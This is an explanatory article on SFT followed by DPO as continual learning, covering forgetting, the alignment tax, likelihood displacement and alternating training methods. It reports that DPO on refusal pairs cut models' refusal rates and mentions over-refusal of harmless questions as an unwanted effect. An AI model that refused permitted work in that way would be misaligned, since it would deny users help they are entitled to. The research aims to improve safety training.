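# Sequential SFT and DPO safety training as continual learning

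## The training stages and the continual-learning view of them

Sequential safety training is the usual way to turn a language model into an assistant that answers ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. Developers first train the model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Many then train it on pairs of answers, one better than the other, often with direct preference optimization (DPO). Each step starts from the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) that the previous one produced, and uses its own data and objective. Researchers in continual learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with training in sequence, have long worried that learning something new tends to damage what a model learned before. In safety training, this would mean that DPO may undo part of SFT, and that either may reduce the model's general ability.

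### From text predictor to assistant

A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues a prompt rather than answering it. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model asked for the capital of France continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. After fine-tuning, the model replies that the capital is Paris.

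SFT produces that change by training the model on prompts that are each paired with one target answer. In a safety dataset, the prompt might be a request for help with a crime and the target a refusal. The amount of data varies widely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant whose SFT used about 13,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert helped to develop, uses around a million examples, most of them written by other models.

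The SFT loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative log-probability of the target answer:

L_SFT = −(1/N) Σ log π(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is its target answer, N is the number of examples, and Σ sums over them. The term π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer given the prompt. Because a model writes one token at a time, this is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36, and the loss on that example is −log 0.36, or about 1.02 (all logarithms here are natural). Pre-training uses the same loss on different data, but in SFT developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce replies and not user questions.

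Nothing in this formula mentions a bad answer. SFT raises the target, and other answers lose probability only because the total must remain one.

### What DPO adds

DPO trains on triples of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, as judged by people or other models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older and more laborious method in which developers first train a separate reward model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. The older method's objective rewards high-scoring answers and subtracts a penalty of β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the language model's output probabilities are from those of the reference model, a frozen copy used as the baseline for measuring change.

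The derivation is short. For any reward r(x, y), the best possible model under that objective has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply, since it sums over every possible answer. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward, which comes out as β log(π/π_ref) plus β log Z(x). A standard model of human choice, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the chance that a person prefers one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards. The Z(x) term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning:

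L_DPO = −log σ(h)

h = β · [ log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ]

The chosen answer is y_w (for "win") and the rejected one is y_l (for "lose"). Each logarithm inside the brackets is a log-ratio, which is positive if the model now gives that answer more probability than the reference model does and negative if it gives less. The function σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)) maps any number to a value between zero and one. Training averages the loss over all pairs. The constant β comes from the old penalty, and a larger β holds the model closer to the reference.

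At the first step of DPO, the model and the reference are usually identical, so both log-ratios and h are zero, σ(h) is 0.5, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +0.5 and the rejected answer has −0.5, with β = 0.2. The chosen answer is now about 1.65 times as probable as under the reference, and the rejected answer about 0.61 times. Then h = 0.2 × (0.5 − (−0.5)) = 0.2, σ(0.2) is 0.550, and the loss is 0.598. The size of the update on a pair is proportional to σ(−h), which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.45. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this weighting concentrates training on pairs that the model still orders wrongly, and they found that a model could degenerate without it.

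The DPO loss can also fall when the chosen answer becomes less probable than it was at the start. Log-ratios of −0.5 for the chosen answer and −1.5 for the rejected one also differ by one, so they give the same h and the same loss of 0.598. Lambert writes that the probabilities of both answers often fall during DPO training, with the rejected one falling further, and describes this as a core issue with the method. If SFT had just made answers like the chosen one more likely, DPO can lower its loss while reversing some of that work.

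In the usual order, the reference model is the SFT model itself, but it only partly prevents forgetting. The DPO loss uses the reference only on the two answers in each pair, so a prompt that appears only in the SFT data has no direct protection. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) make a version of this argument in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, where they hold that KL regularization cannot avoid forgetting when the preference data differ from the SFT data. When they run DPO before SFT, they have no earlier SFT model to copy, so they build a reference by training on the chosen answers.

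On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data come from anywhere else. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, class both SFT and the common offline form of preference training as off-policy. In the original DPO procedure, developers sample both answers in each pair from the reference model, but Rafailov and colleagues expected that people would prefer to reuse public preference datasets. A model trained on those datasets learns to rank answers that it might rarely have written itself.

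### Continual learning

Here, a stage is one continuous period of training with one dataset and one objective. Continual learning is the study of models that learn from a succession of such stages, typically with little or no access to the earlier data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the goal as a model that learns things one by one and behaves as if it had seen them all at once. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which adapting to new data sharply reduces performance on the old. It arises because a learner needs both enough plasticity to take in new information and enough stability to keep what was useful, a tension that *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls the stability-plasticity dilemma.

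The classic remedies fall into three families. Regularization adds a penalty for moving away from the old model, often a heavier one for the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. Replay mixes some of the old data, or an imitation of it, into the new training. Gradient methods alter the update so that it does not conflict with old tasks. *LibContinual* (2025), which presents a software library of 19 continual-learning methods, describes this as treating learning as "a constrained optimization problem". Both *LibContinual* and Wang and colleagues count five families, adding methods that work on the model's internal representations and methods that give each task its own parameters. The boundaries between families are loose, since a penalty or a replayed example also changes the direction of the update.

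Continual-learning research uses backward transfer to measure how later training affects an earlier task. With two stages, it is the score on the first task after the second stage minus the score on that task just after the first stage. A negative value is forgetting. A positive value, which is also possible, is positive transfer and means the second stage improved performance on the first task. Forgetting here means a drop in measured performance. It does not show that the knowledge has gone from the weights, because the model might still have an ability that it does not display under the test's conditions.

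### Three things that can shift

Between one stage and the next, the prompts can change, the answers can change, and the loss can change. A difference in prompts or answers is a distribution shift. A difference in the loss is an objective shift. Sequences that look alike on a diagram of the training pipeline can differ a good deal on these points:

| Sequence | Prompts | Answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
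| Pre-training, then SFT | Raw text gives way to user requests | Raw text gives way to target answers | Nearly the same |
| SFT, then SFT on a new subject | Different | Different | Same |
| SFT, then DPO on an unrelated preference set | Different | Different | Different |
| SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO on the same pairs | Same | Chosen ones the same, rejected ones new | Different |

Classic continual learning mostly concerns the kind of sequence in the second row. Wang and colleagues define a task by the distribution of its training samples. The eight typical scenarios they list vary in their inputs, their labels, the timing of the data and whether the model is given the task's identity, but none changes the loss between tasks. For example, a network might learn to classify birds and then cars, with the same classification loss for both.

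SFT followed by DPO does not fit that pattern. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, call it "heterogeneous continual learning" because both the data and the objective change from stage to stage. They also note that the model must preserve a broad range of abilities across many domains, rather than the short list of earlier tasks in the classic case. Results from the classic case may therefore not carry over. For example, a method that protects an old classification task from a new one may not protect what a model learned in likelihood training from preference training.

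The change of loss also complicates measurement. An SFT loss of 1.02 and a DPO loss of 0.598 are on different scales, unlike accuracy on birds and accuracy on cars. Whether an improvement in one loss outweighs a worsening of the other depends on the weight chosen for each.

Safety training also fits the analogy imperfectly because it is partly meant to remove behaviour, whereas continual learning normally treats every earlier task as worth keeping. For example, a model that used to comply with a request for malware is supposed to refuse it after safety training. The same training can also make the model refuse a harmless question about computer viruses, which is an unwanted effect called over-refusal. A count of changed answers alone doesn't distinguish the intended changes from the unwanted ones.

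### The alignment tax

The usual name for the cost is the alignment tax, the loss of general ability that accompanies safety or preference training. Sun and colleagues define it as a difference between two scores:

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_before) − Φ(θ_after)

θ stands for the model's weights, and Φ is its score on a fixed suite of general tests. A positive result means the model has lost general ability. The measure is backward transfer with the sign reversed and general ability in place of the first task.

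How informative the formula is depends on the choice of starting model and test suite. The definition takes the pre-trained model as the "before", but Sun and colleagues start their experiments from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which their developers had already fine-tuned. A tax measured from these models includes only the performance lost to additional safety training, not any lost during the developers' own fine-tuning. The choice of tests matters because an average can hide losses on some tests behind gains on others.

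The concern that alignment might make models weaker is older than DPO. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested it in models of up to 52 billion parameters. The main intervention was a prompt of 14 sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, placed before the test question. On two sets of Python programming problems, the smaller models did markedly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so these losses cannot have been forgetting in the continual-learning sense. A drop in scores is therefore not enough to show that training erased something.

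For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 with SFT, then trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, and then used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to raise the reward. The resulting models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and a test of French-to-English translation. The researchers were concerned about this loss, called an alignment tax, because a high tax gives people an incentive to use the unaligned model.

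"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested two remedies for the drops in benchmark scores after PPO training. A continual-learning researcher would recognize them as regularization and replay. The first strengthened the KL penalty already used in PPO. Raising it to 100 times its default strength in a 1.3-billion-parameter model reduced the reward substantially, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. The second remedy, mixing pre-training text into the PPO stage, worked much better. With eight pre-training examples for every reinforcement-learning episode, labelers' preferences for the model's answers barely changed. InstructGPT trained with this mixture overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, but remained behind on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

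This is good early evidence that keeping a model's outputs close to the old ones on new prompts is a poor substitute for the old data. It may not apply to DPO, which uses its reference model differently, and the penalty experiment covered only the smallest model. Training practice has also changed. Lambert describes leading models in 2026 that go through many rounds of training, and recipes that train several specialist models separately and then distil them into one. Developers do not publish the full details of the most complex of these. The controlled experiments on SFT and DPO mostly use a much simpler sequence and open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, many of them from 2024.

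The cause is also unclear in InstructGPT. The prompts, the answers and the loss all changed between pre-training and PPO, so the lower score on DROP could have come from any of them. An ordinary run of SFT and then DPO has the same problem, because the later stage might damage the earlier one through the change in data, the change in objective, or something more mundane. Sun and colleagues favour conflicting updates as the explanation, but grant that data curation, badly specified objectives, poorly calibrated refusals, optimizer settings and oversensitive benchmarks may all contribute. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to score the model before and after every stage, then rerun the later stage with one factor held fixed, for example with the same prompts and a new loss, or new prompts and the same loss. If the damage disappears once the data match, distribution shift is the most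 likely cause. If it persists, the loss and the training settings need a closer look.

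## How one training step can undo an earlier one

A later stage of training can damage an earlier one only by changing the weights. Each update moves the weights in a direction that lowers the new loss, and this also changes the old loss. For a small update, one can estimate the change in the old loss from that loss's shape near the current weights.

### Slope and curvature

Let L be the loss of the earlier stage, θ the weights when the new stage begins, and Δ the change that the new stage makes to them. A Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a function near a point, gives

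L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The gradient g lists the slope of the earlier loss along each weight. The first-order term, g·Δ, multiplies each slope by the change in that weight and adds up the results. It is positive if the new stage starts by raising the earlier loss, and negative if it starts by lowering that loss, which improves the old skill. The Hessian H describes the curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. The second-order term grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the length of a move quadruples it. The formula leaves out higher-order terms, so it can be badly wrong for a long move.

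A model with two weights, a and b, shows how the terms behave. Suppose the earlier loss is ½(10a² + 0.1b²), which is steep along a, nearly flat along b, and lowest at (0, 0). The new stage moves the weights by (0.3, 1).

| Starting point | Move | First-order damage | Second-order damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | (0.3, 1) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| (0, 0) | (0.3, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
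| (0.1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The totals are exact here because the loss is quadratic. The model moves more than three times as far along b as along a, but the movement along a causes 0.45 of the 0.5 in second-order damage.

### Why the angle between gradients can mislead

Sun and colleagues consider only the first-order term. In their account, a safety update interferes with a general ability when part of the update lies along that ability's gradient, and removing that part protects the ability to first order. At (0.1, 0), the gradient is (1, 0), so the trimmed move is (0, 1) and the damage falls from 0.8 to 0.05. At the minimum, the gradient is zero, so the method removes nothing and the full move does 0.5 damage. Trimming it to (0, 1) would have prevented nine-tenths of that damage.

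Very close to the minimum, the angle is misleading. At (0.001, 0) the cosine between the gradient and the move is 0.29, the same as at (0.1, 0), but the first-order damage is only 0.003. At (−0.001, 0) the cosine is −0.29, which would suggest that the new stage helps the old one. Yet the total damage is almost the same at both points, 0.503 at (0.001, 0) and 0.497 at (−0.001, 0). The cosine ignores the gradient's length, which is very short after a stage has converged.

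*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) explains forgetting through the second-order term. It assumes that the first task has converged, so that g·Δ can be dropped, and bounds what remains by ½λ‖Δ‖², where λ is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Flatter minima and shorter moves should then both reduce forgetting. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on networks that learned to classify handwritten digits, using training settings such as dropout and a decaying learning rate to favour flat minima. The forgetting score was 1.6 with those settings on both tasks, 4.8 with them on the first task only, 12.5 on the second only, and 19.4 on neither. They caution that the bound is probably loose in large networks, where a move is unlikely to line up with the most sharply curved direction.

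*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) measured both terms instead of assuming one away, using small networks (all under 300,000 weights) trained on pairs of image-classification tasks. When a network had learned the old task well, that task's gradient was only 2–7% as long as the new task's. The first-order term still accounted for 25–35% of the early damage when forgetting was slow, and 10–12% when it was fast. When a network had only half learned the old task, the old gradient was 38–94% as long as the new one, and the first-order share rose to 57% when forgetting was slow. Convergence is therefore a matter of degree, and the first-order term matters more when the earlier training is less complete.

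Work on language models uses the same reasoning. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the first-order term as close to zero for abilities that the base model already fits well, so forgetting depends mostly on curvature. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) expresses the damage as the squared distance the weights move times the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning.

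Safety tasks provide some direct evidence too. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on one task and then another, and estimated the largest curvature after the first. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in later forgetting. Two of the three safety tasks, one on social bias and one on recognizing toxic statements, ended in much sharper minima than the science and common-sense tasks. That could be one reason safety training is fragile, but the result is based on only six first tasks, with the curvature estimated from 50 examples each. Ung and colleagues also found more forgetting with a higher learning rate in the second stage, which fits the formula because a higher rate usually moves the weights further. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports the same pattern in SFT.

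Forgetting depends on the direction of the update as well as the curvature at the old minimum. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) held the first task fixed and found that forgetting varied a good deal with the choice of the second. Constraining the direction only approximately still leaves a risk of forgetting. Cosentino (2026) proved in *PLATE* that if the permitted updates can change the model's outputs on old inputs even slightly, at least one of them increases the old loss. The proof assumes a link between those output changes and curvature.

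### How DPO can lower the chosen answer

The discussion so far applies to any two losses, but SFT and DPO both act on the probability of the chosen answer. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, so it is the same when they are −2 and −3 as when they are +0.5 and −0.5. In the first case, the chosen answer has dropped to about 14% of its probability under the reference model, and the SFT loss on it has risen by 2. In the second case, that loss has fallen by 0.5.

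The first-order term shows when a DPO step on a single pair will have this effect. Let u be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and v that of the rejected answer. With learning rate η, the step is

Δ = ηβσ(−h)(u − v)

and the SFT loss on the chosen answer changes by about

−ηβσ(−h)(u·u − u·v)

Here u is the chosen answer's gradient and v is the rejected answer's. Normally u·u is larger than u·v, and the loss on the chosen answer falls. But if the two gradients point in similar directions and v is longer, u·v can exceed u·u. Training that lowers the rejected answer's probability then lowers the chosen answer's probability too.

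During preference training, the average log-probability of the preferred answers can fall even when the training succeeds. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Earlier researchers had attributed it to limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the SFT stage. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, with a single token for each answer. In each prompt, they asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a random prompt and averaged the results over ten such runs.

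Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was harmless, because the probability went to other spellings of "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. The proposed explanation involves the vector that a model stores for each token. The update favours tokens whose vectors align with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. If those two tokens mean nearly the same thing, much of their shared meaning cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining difference may point in an unrelated or even opposite direction. The effect also appeared in base models that had not gone through SFT.

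Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure for longer answers, the CHES score, from the vectors the model computes internally as it processes each answer. To calculate it, they sum the vectors over each answer, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen answer's sum, which gives it the same form as u·v − u·u. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The probability of the chosen answers fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the falls.

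The safety experiment is the most relevant to sequential training, because it started from models that already refused most harmful requests. Razin and colleagues had each model write two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench and always ranked refusals above compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs still undid a large part of the earlier safety training. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

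### Where the lost probability goes

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) analyzes how one update on one example changes the probability of some other answer. It splits the first-order change into three factors: the push from the loss on the training example, how strongly the model links the two examples, and a term that converts the result into probabilities, given what the model currently predicts. In a digit classifier, for example, learning from a picture of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for a picture of a 9, because the network treats the two shapes as similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same decomposition to over-refusal, where the concern is that training on one prompt changes the response to another.

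Unlike SFT, DPO also pushes down the probability of a rejected answer, which can shift probability from other answers to the most likely one. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For example, if a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, one downward step on the last token (with a learning rate of 1, acting directly on the scores that determine the probabilities) changes them to about 0.959, 0.038 and 0.003. The middle token loses more than half its probability even though the step didn't target it, while the most likely token gains. The effect is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely. Real DPO also pushes up the chosen answer, which Ren and Sutherland acknowledge makes the outcome more complicated.

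Their experiments used 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets and models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts, including paraphrases and random sentences. During SFT, the log-probability of the chosen answers rose from about −130 to −90. During DPO, nearly every answer became less likely. The exception was the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position, which rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. They suggest that this may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training. The decline in other answers was worse when SFT had run longer.

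The two accounts agree on the arithmetic but attribute the problem to different data. Ren and Sutherland emphasize off-policy pairs, whose rejected answers the model would rarely write. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly attributes squeezing in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected answers that are too easy to tell from good ones. Razin and colleagues emphasize pairs whose two answers are too similar. Their safety results are hard to explain by off-policy data, because the pairs that caused the collapse in refusals were on-policy, whereas a set of human-labelled answers written by other models caused no displacement. For safety data, at least, on-policy sampling therefore does not guarantee that displacement will be avoided, particularly if the model already refuses and both answers in a pair are refusals.

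Some DPO steps do make the preferred answer more likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one step on an isolated pair had this effect and made the other answer less likely, as intended. Answers similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. The paper suggests that this spillover could produce displacement in larger datasets. The result is compatible with the single-prompt failures, which developed over many steps and involved closely related tokens.

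### Attempts at repair

Razin and colleagues prevented the collapse in refusals by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. With this subset, DPO raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The SFT term penalizes any fall in the chosen answer's probability, whereas the DPO loss alone does not if the rejected answer's probability falls further.

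Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely when DPO begins pushing them down. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against the ordinary one, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. This method may suit data in which both answers are acceptable. In safety data, the rejected answer may be instructions for a crime, and a developer would have to train the model to give them before using DPO to make them less likely.

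Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, changed the loss instead. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts for four epochs. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. Their alternative, SquaredPO, restrains an answer more strongly as its probability falls, and reduced that figure to 4.21%. Chosen answers still became less likely on average, but by less than under DPO.

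The effect on quality took longer to appear. After one epoch, the DPO model won 51.8% of comparisons with the model it started from, slightly more than SquaredPO's 50.8%. After four epochs, it won 34.7%, against 51.0% for SquaredPO. Displacement is therefore not always harmful, and a single pass over the data may avoid the worst of the harm. Pipano and colleagues used a β of only 0.01, which lets the model move far from its starting point before the DPO updates weaken, and they did not tune any settings for SquaredPO.

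*ACPO* (2026) reports a similar result for models that handle images and text. Under DPO, the chosen answers' log-ratios rose at first, then fell markedly after step 1,000. A constraint that treats the chosen and rejected answers differently kept them steady.

### Why the reference model does not hold the old behaviour in place

DPO's reference model does little to prevent this on a given pair, even though its purpose is to keep training from straying too far. It appears in the formula for Δ only through σ(−h), which can shrink the step but not change its direction, u − v. A chosen answer with a log-ratio of −2 therefore gets no pull back towards its old probability.

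This can happen even though DPO is derived from an objective whose KL penalty discourages moving away from the reference model. Pipano and colleagues explain why by proving that the same DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the preference data. Under that objective, if some answer outside the dataset would earn at least as high a reward as those in it, every optimal solution cuts the probability of the dataset's answers, including the chosen one, to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference value. That condition is easy to meet, since each prompt has two answers in the dataset and countless possible alternatives. However, the theorem describes optimal solutions, and a short training run may stop well before reaching one.

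Even a full KL penalty would apply only to the new stage's prompts, so training on harmful requests could still change how the model translates, because both tasks use the same weights. Sun and colleagues add that such penalties are soft constraints, which discourage change in general without isolating the part of an update that harms an older ability.

When training has several stages, developers usually also reset the reference model. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on two preference objectives in turn, using the current model as the new reference at the start of each stage. They say this mirrors common practice. Earlier preferences changed even though the second stage's gradients were nearly at right angles to those of the first objective. The second-order term would allow this.

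Resetting the reference also resets the measured drift to zero. If an answer's log-probability falls by 0.5 in each of three stages, the total drop from the original model is 1.5, which leaves the answer about 22% as likely as it was. The drop from the third stage's reference is only 0.5. For this reason, Bhandari and colleagues scored every checkpoint against the fixed starting model. If that model were also the training reference in every stage, the loss would include the accumulated drift, but only for answers in the current stage's data.

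## Proofs that training in sequence falls short of training jointly

A Taylor expansion shows how a change in the weights affects an earlier loss, but some of that effect may be unavoidable if the model is to learn the new objective. One can identify the avoidable damage by comparing the finished model with the best model that training on both datasets together could have produced. Fernando and colleagues proved that a model trained in sequence can fall short of that best model by a fixed amount, however long the stages run.

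### The joint loss

The standard is the lowest value of a weighted sum of the two losses:

L_joint = λ · L_DPO + (1 − λ) · L_SFT

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a developer who cares more about the preference data than about the example answers would set it higher. A model's gap is its joint loss minus the lowest joint loss that any setting of its parameters achieves.

A model with one parameter gives the intuition. Suppose the first stage has the loss (θ − 1)² and the second has (θ + 1)². The first stage moves θ to 1. The second stage minimizes only its own loss, so it moves θ to −1. With equal weights, the joint loss there is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, while its minimum is 1, at θ = 0. A longer second stage does not help, because it only brings θ closer to −1.

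If the first loss has weight λ, the gap at −1 is 4λ². The gap is 1 for equal weights but only 0.04 for λ = 0.1, so a gap that never closes can still be small. This is only an analogy, because the real SFT and DPO losses are logarithmic and may have no finite minimum.

### The theorem and its proof

Fernando and colleagues analyse DPO followed by SFT, with T steps in each stage. They assume a softmax model in which each pair of a prompt and an answer has a fixed feature vector φ of bounded norm. The model gives the answer a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ), where θ is the vector of trained parameters. This is roughly a language model in which only the last layer can learn. Both losses are then convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and any failure must come from the order of training.

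Under these assumptions, there are DPO and SFT datasets for which the gap stays above a positive constant once T is large enough. This holds for any λ strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof needs only one weight, one preference pair and one SFT example, with two possible answers to each prompt. The features are chosen to give these losses:

L_DPO = log(1 + e^(θ/2 + 5))

L_SFT = log(1 + e^(−θ/2))

The DPO loss falls as θ decreases, and the SFT loss falls as θ increases. The joint loss, which is the average of the two, is lowest at θ = −5, where both losses are about 2.58. At θ = 0, the DPO loss is 5.01 and the SFT loss is 0.69, so the joint loss is 2.85, and it keeps rising as θ increases. To prove that training in sequence ends more than 0.25 above the lowest joint loss, it is therefore enough to show that it ends at θ ≥ 0.

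DPO starts at θ = 0 and moves down. Its steps stay close to full length until θ nears −10, then shrink, but enough steps still take θ past −10. SFT then starts where DPO ended and moves back up.

Reflecting DPO's path around −5 gives a path that starts at −10, moves up, and follows the same update rule as SFT. The actual SFT path starts lower than the reflected one. Fernando and colleagues prove that two such paths cannot cross if the steps are small enough, so the SFT path stays lower. Steps are longer at lower values of θ, so each SFT step is at least as long as the matching DPO step. Since both stages have the same number of steps, SFT climbs at least as far as DPO descended, and θ ends at zero or above.

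The calculation uses λ = ½, but the example also works for other weights. As T grows, SFT increases θ without limit while the best compromise stays finite, so the gap keeps growing, though slowly.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves only that some pairs of datasets produce a gap between training in sequence and training jointly. Fernando and colleagues built their two datasets to conflict, and a model with a single weight cannot fit both. With two weights, a and b, and losses of (a − 1)² and (b + 1)², training in sequence minimizes both losses and leaves no gap. A model with billions of weights has far more room to fit two datasets, so a developer cannot use the theorem to predict whether a particular pair will produce a gap.

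Fernando and colleagues looked for signs of conflict between their two experimental datasets. They paired the most similar prompts and found similarity scores of about 0.57 to 0.78, which seemed to reflect sentence structure more than meaning. In some pairs, the preferred answer from one dataset had almost nothing in common with the target answer from the other. They consider this a possible conflict, but less conclusive than the constructed example. This is weak evidence because good answers to two different questions would also have little in common.

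The theorem also concerns a second stage that runs for a long time. In the example with squared losses, θ passes through the best compromise on its way from 1 to −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent reaches θ = 0.024 after three steps, where the joint loss is 1.0006, so stopping there would remove almost the whole gap. Early stopping is less reliable in a model with many weights, because the path from one minimum to the other may miss the best compromise.

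The theorem also doesn't cover the usual order, SFT and then DPO. In that order, the SFT model becomes the reference, which changes the DPO loss. Suppose the same two training examples are used in the usual order, with β = 1 and θ starting at zero. SFT raises θ to some value r, and an equally long DPO stage then brings it back to exactly zero, undoing SFT's effect. Training in sequence still falls short of training jointly in this example, but the gap for equal weights never exceeds 0.35, whereas it grows without limit in the order that Fernando and colleagues analysed.

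### Two ways to alternate

One alternative is to minimize the joint loss directly, computing both gradients at every step and adding them with weights λ and 1 − λ. Fernando and colleagues call this Mix. It takes a lot of compute because each step processes examples from both datasets. They propose two methods that need less compute, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, which update the model on only one objective at a time.

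ALRIGHT chooses the objective at random:

1. Pick DPO with probability λ, or SFT with probability 1 − λ.
2. Draw examples from the matching dataset.
3. Take one gradient step on that loss, then repeat.

With λ = 0.25, about a quarter of the steps are DPO steps. Any single step may raise the other loss, but on average the steps follow the slope of the joint loss. Under the same assumptions as the lower bound, Fernando and colleagues prove that the expected gap shrinks at a rate of O(log T/√T). Ignoring a constant factor, this bound is about 0.46 for 100 steps, 0.09 for 10,000 and 0.014 for a million. ALRIGHT is therefore guaranteed to approach the best compromise for the chosen λ, but if the datasets conflict, the model will still do worse on each than it could have done on that one alone.

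MAXRIGHT chooses the objective that is further from its own optimum:

1. Before the main run, train separately on each objective to estimate the lowest loss it can reach.
2. During the main run, measure how far each loss is above that value.
3. Multiply the DPO distance by λ and the SFT distance by 1 − λ.
4. Take a step on the objective with the larger result, then repeat.

If λ is 0.5, the DPO loss is 0.60 with a best value of 0.40, and the SFT loss is 1.50 with a best value of 1.40, then the weighted distances are 0.10 for DPO and 0.05 for SFT, so MAXRIGHT takes a DPO step next. Evaluating both losses at every step would use up much of the compute the method saves, so in practice MAXRIGHT evaluates both only every few steps. In between, it updates the distance for the objective it is training and reuses an old value for the other. Fernando and colleagues used an interval of 10 steps in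 their main experiments. When they tried 1,000, the model swung back and forth between the objectives and ended up far from a good compromise.

Only ALRIGHT has a convergence proof. MAXRIGHT also needs the two preliminary training runs, although a developer can reuse their results for different values of λ.

### Results on Pythia-1B and Llama-3-8B

Fernando and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia-1B and Llama-3-8B, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For SFT, they used 24,000 examples from Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. For DPO, they used 8,000 pairs for Pythia and 6,000 for Llama, from a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

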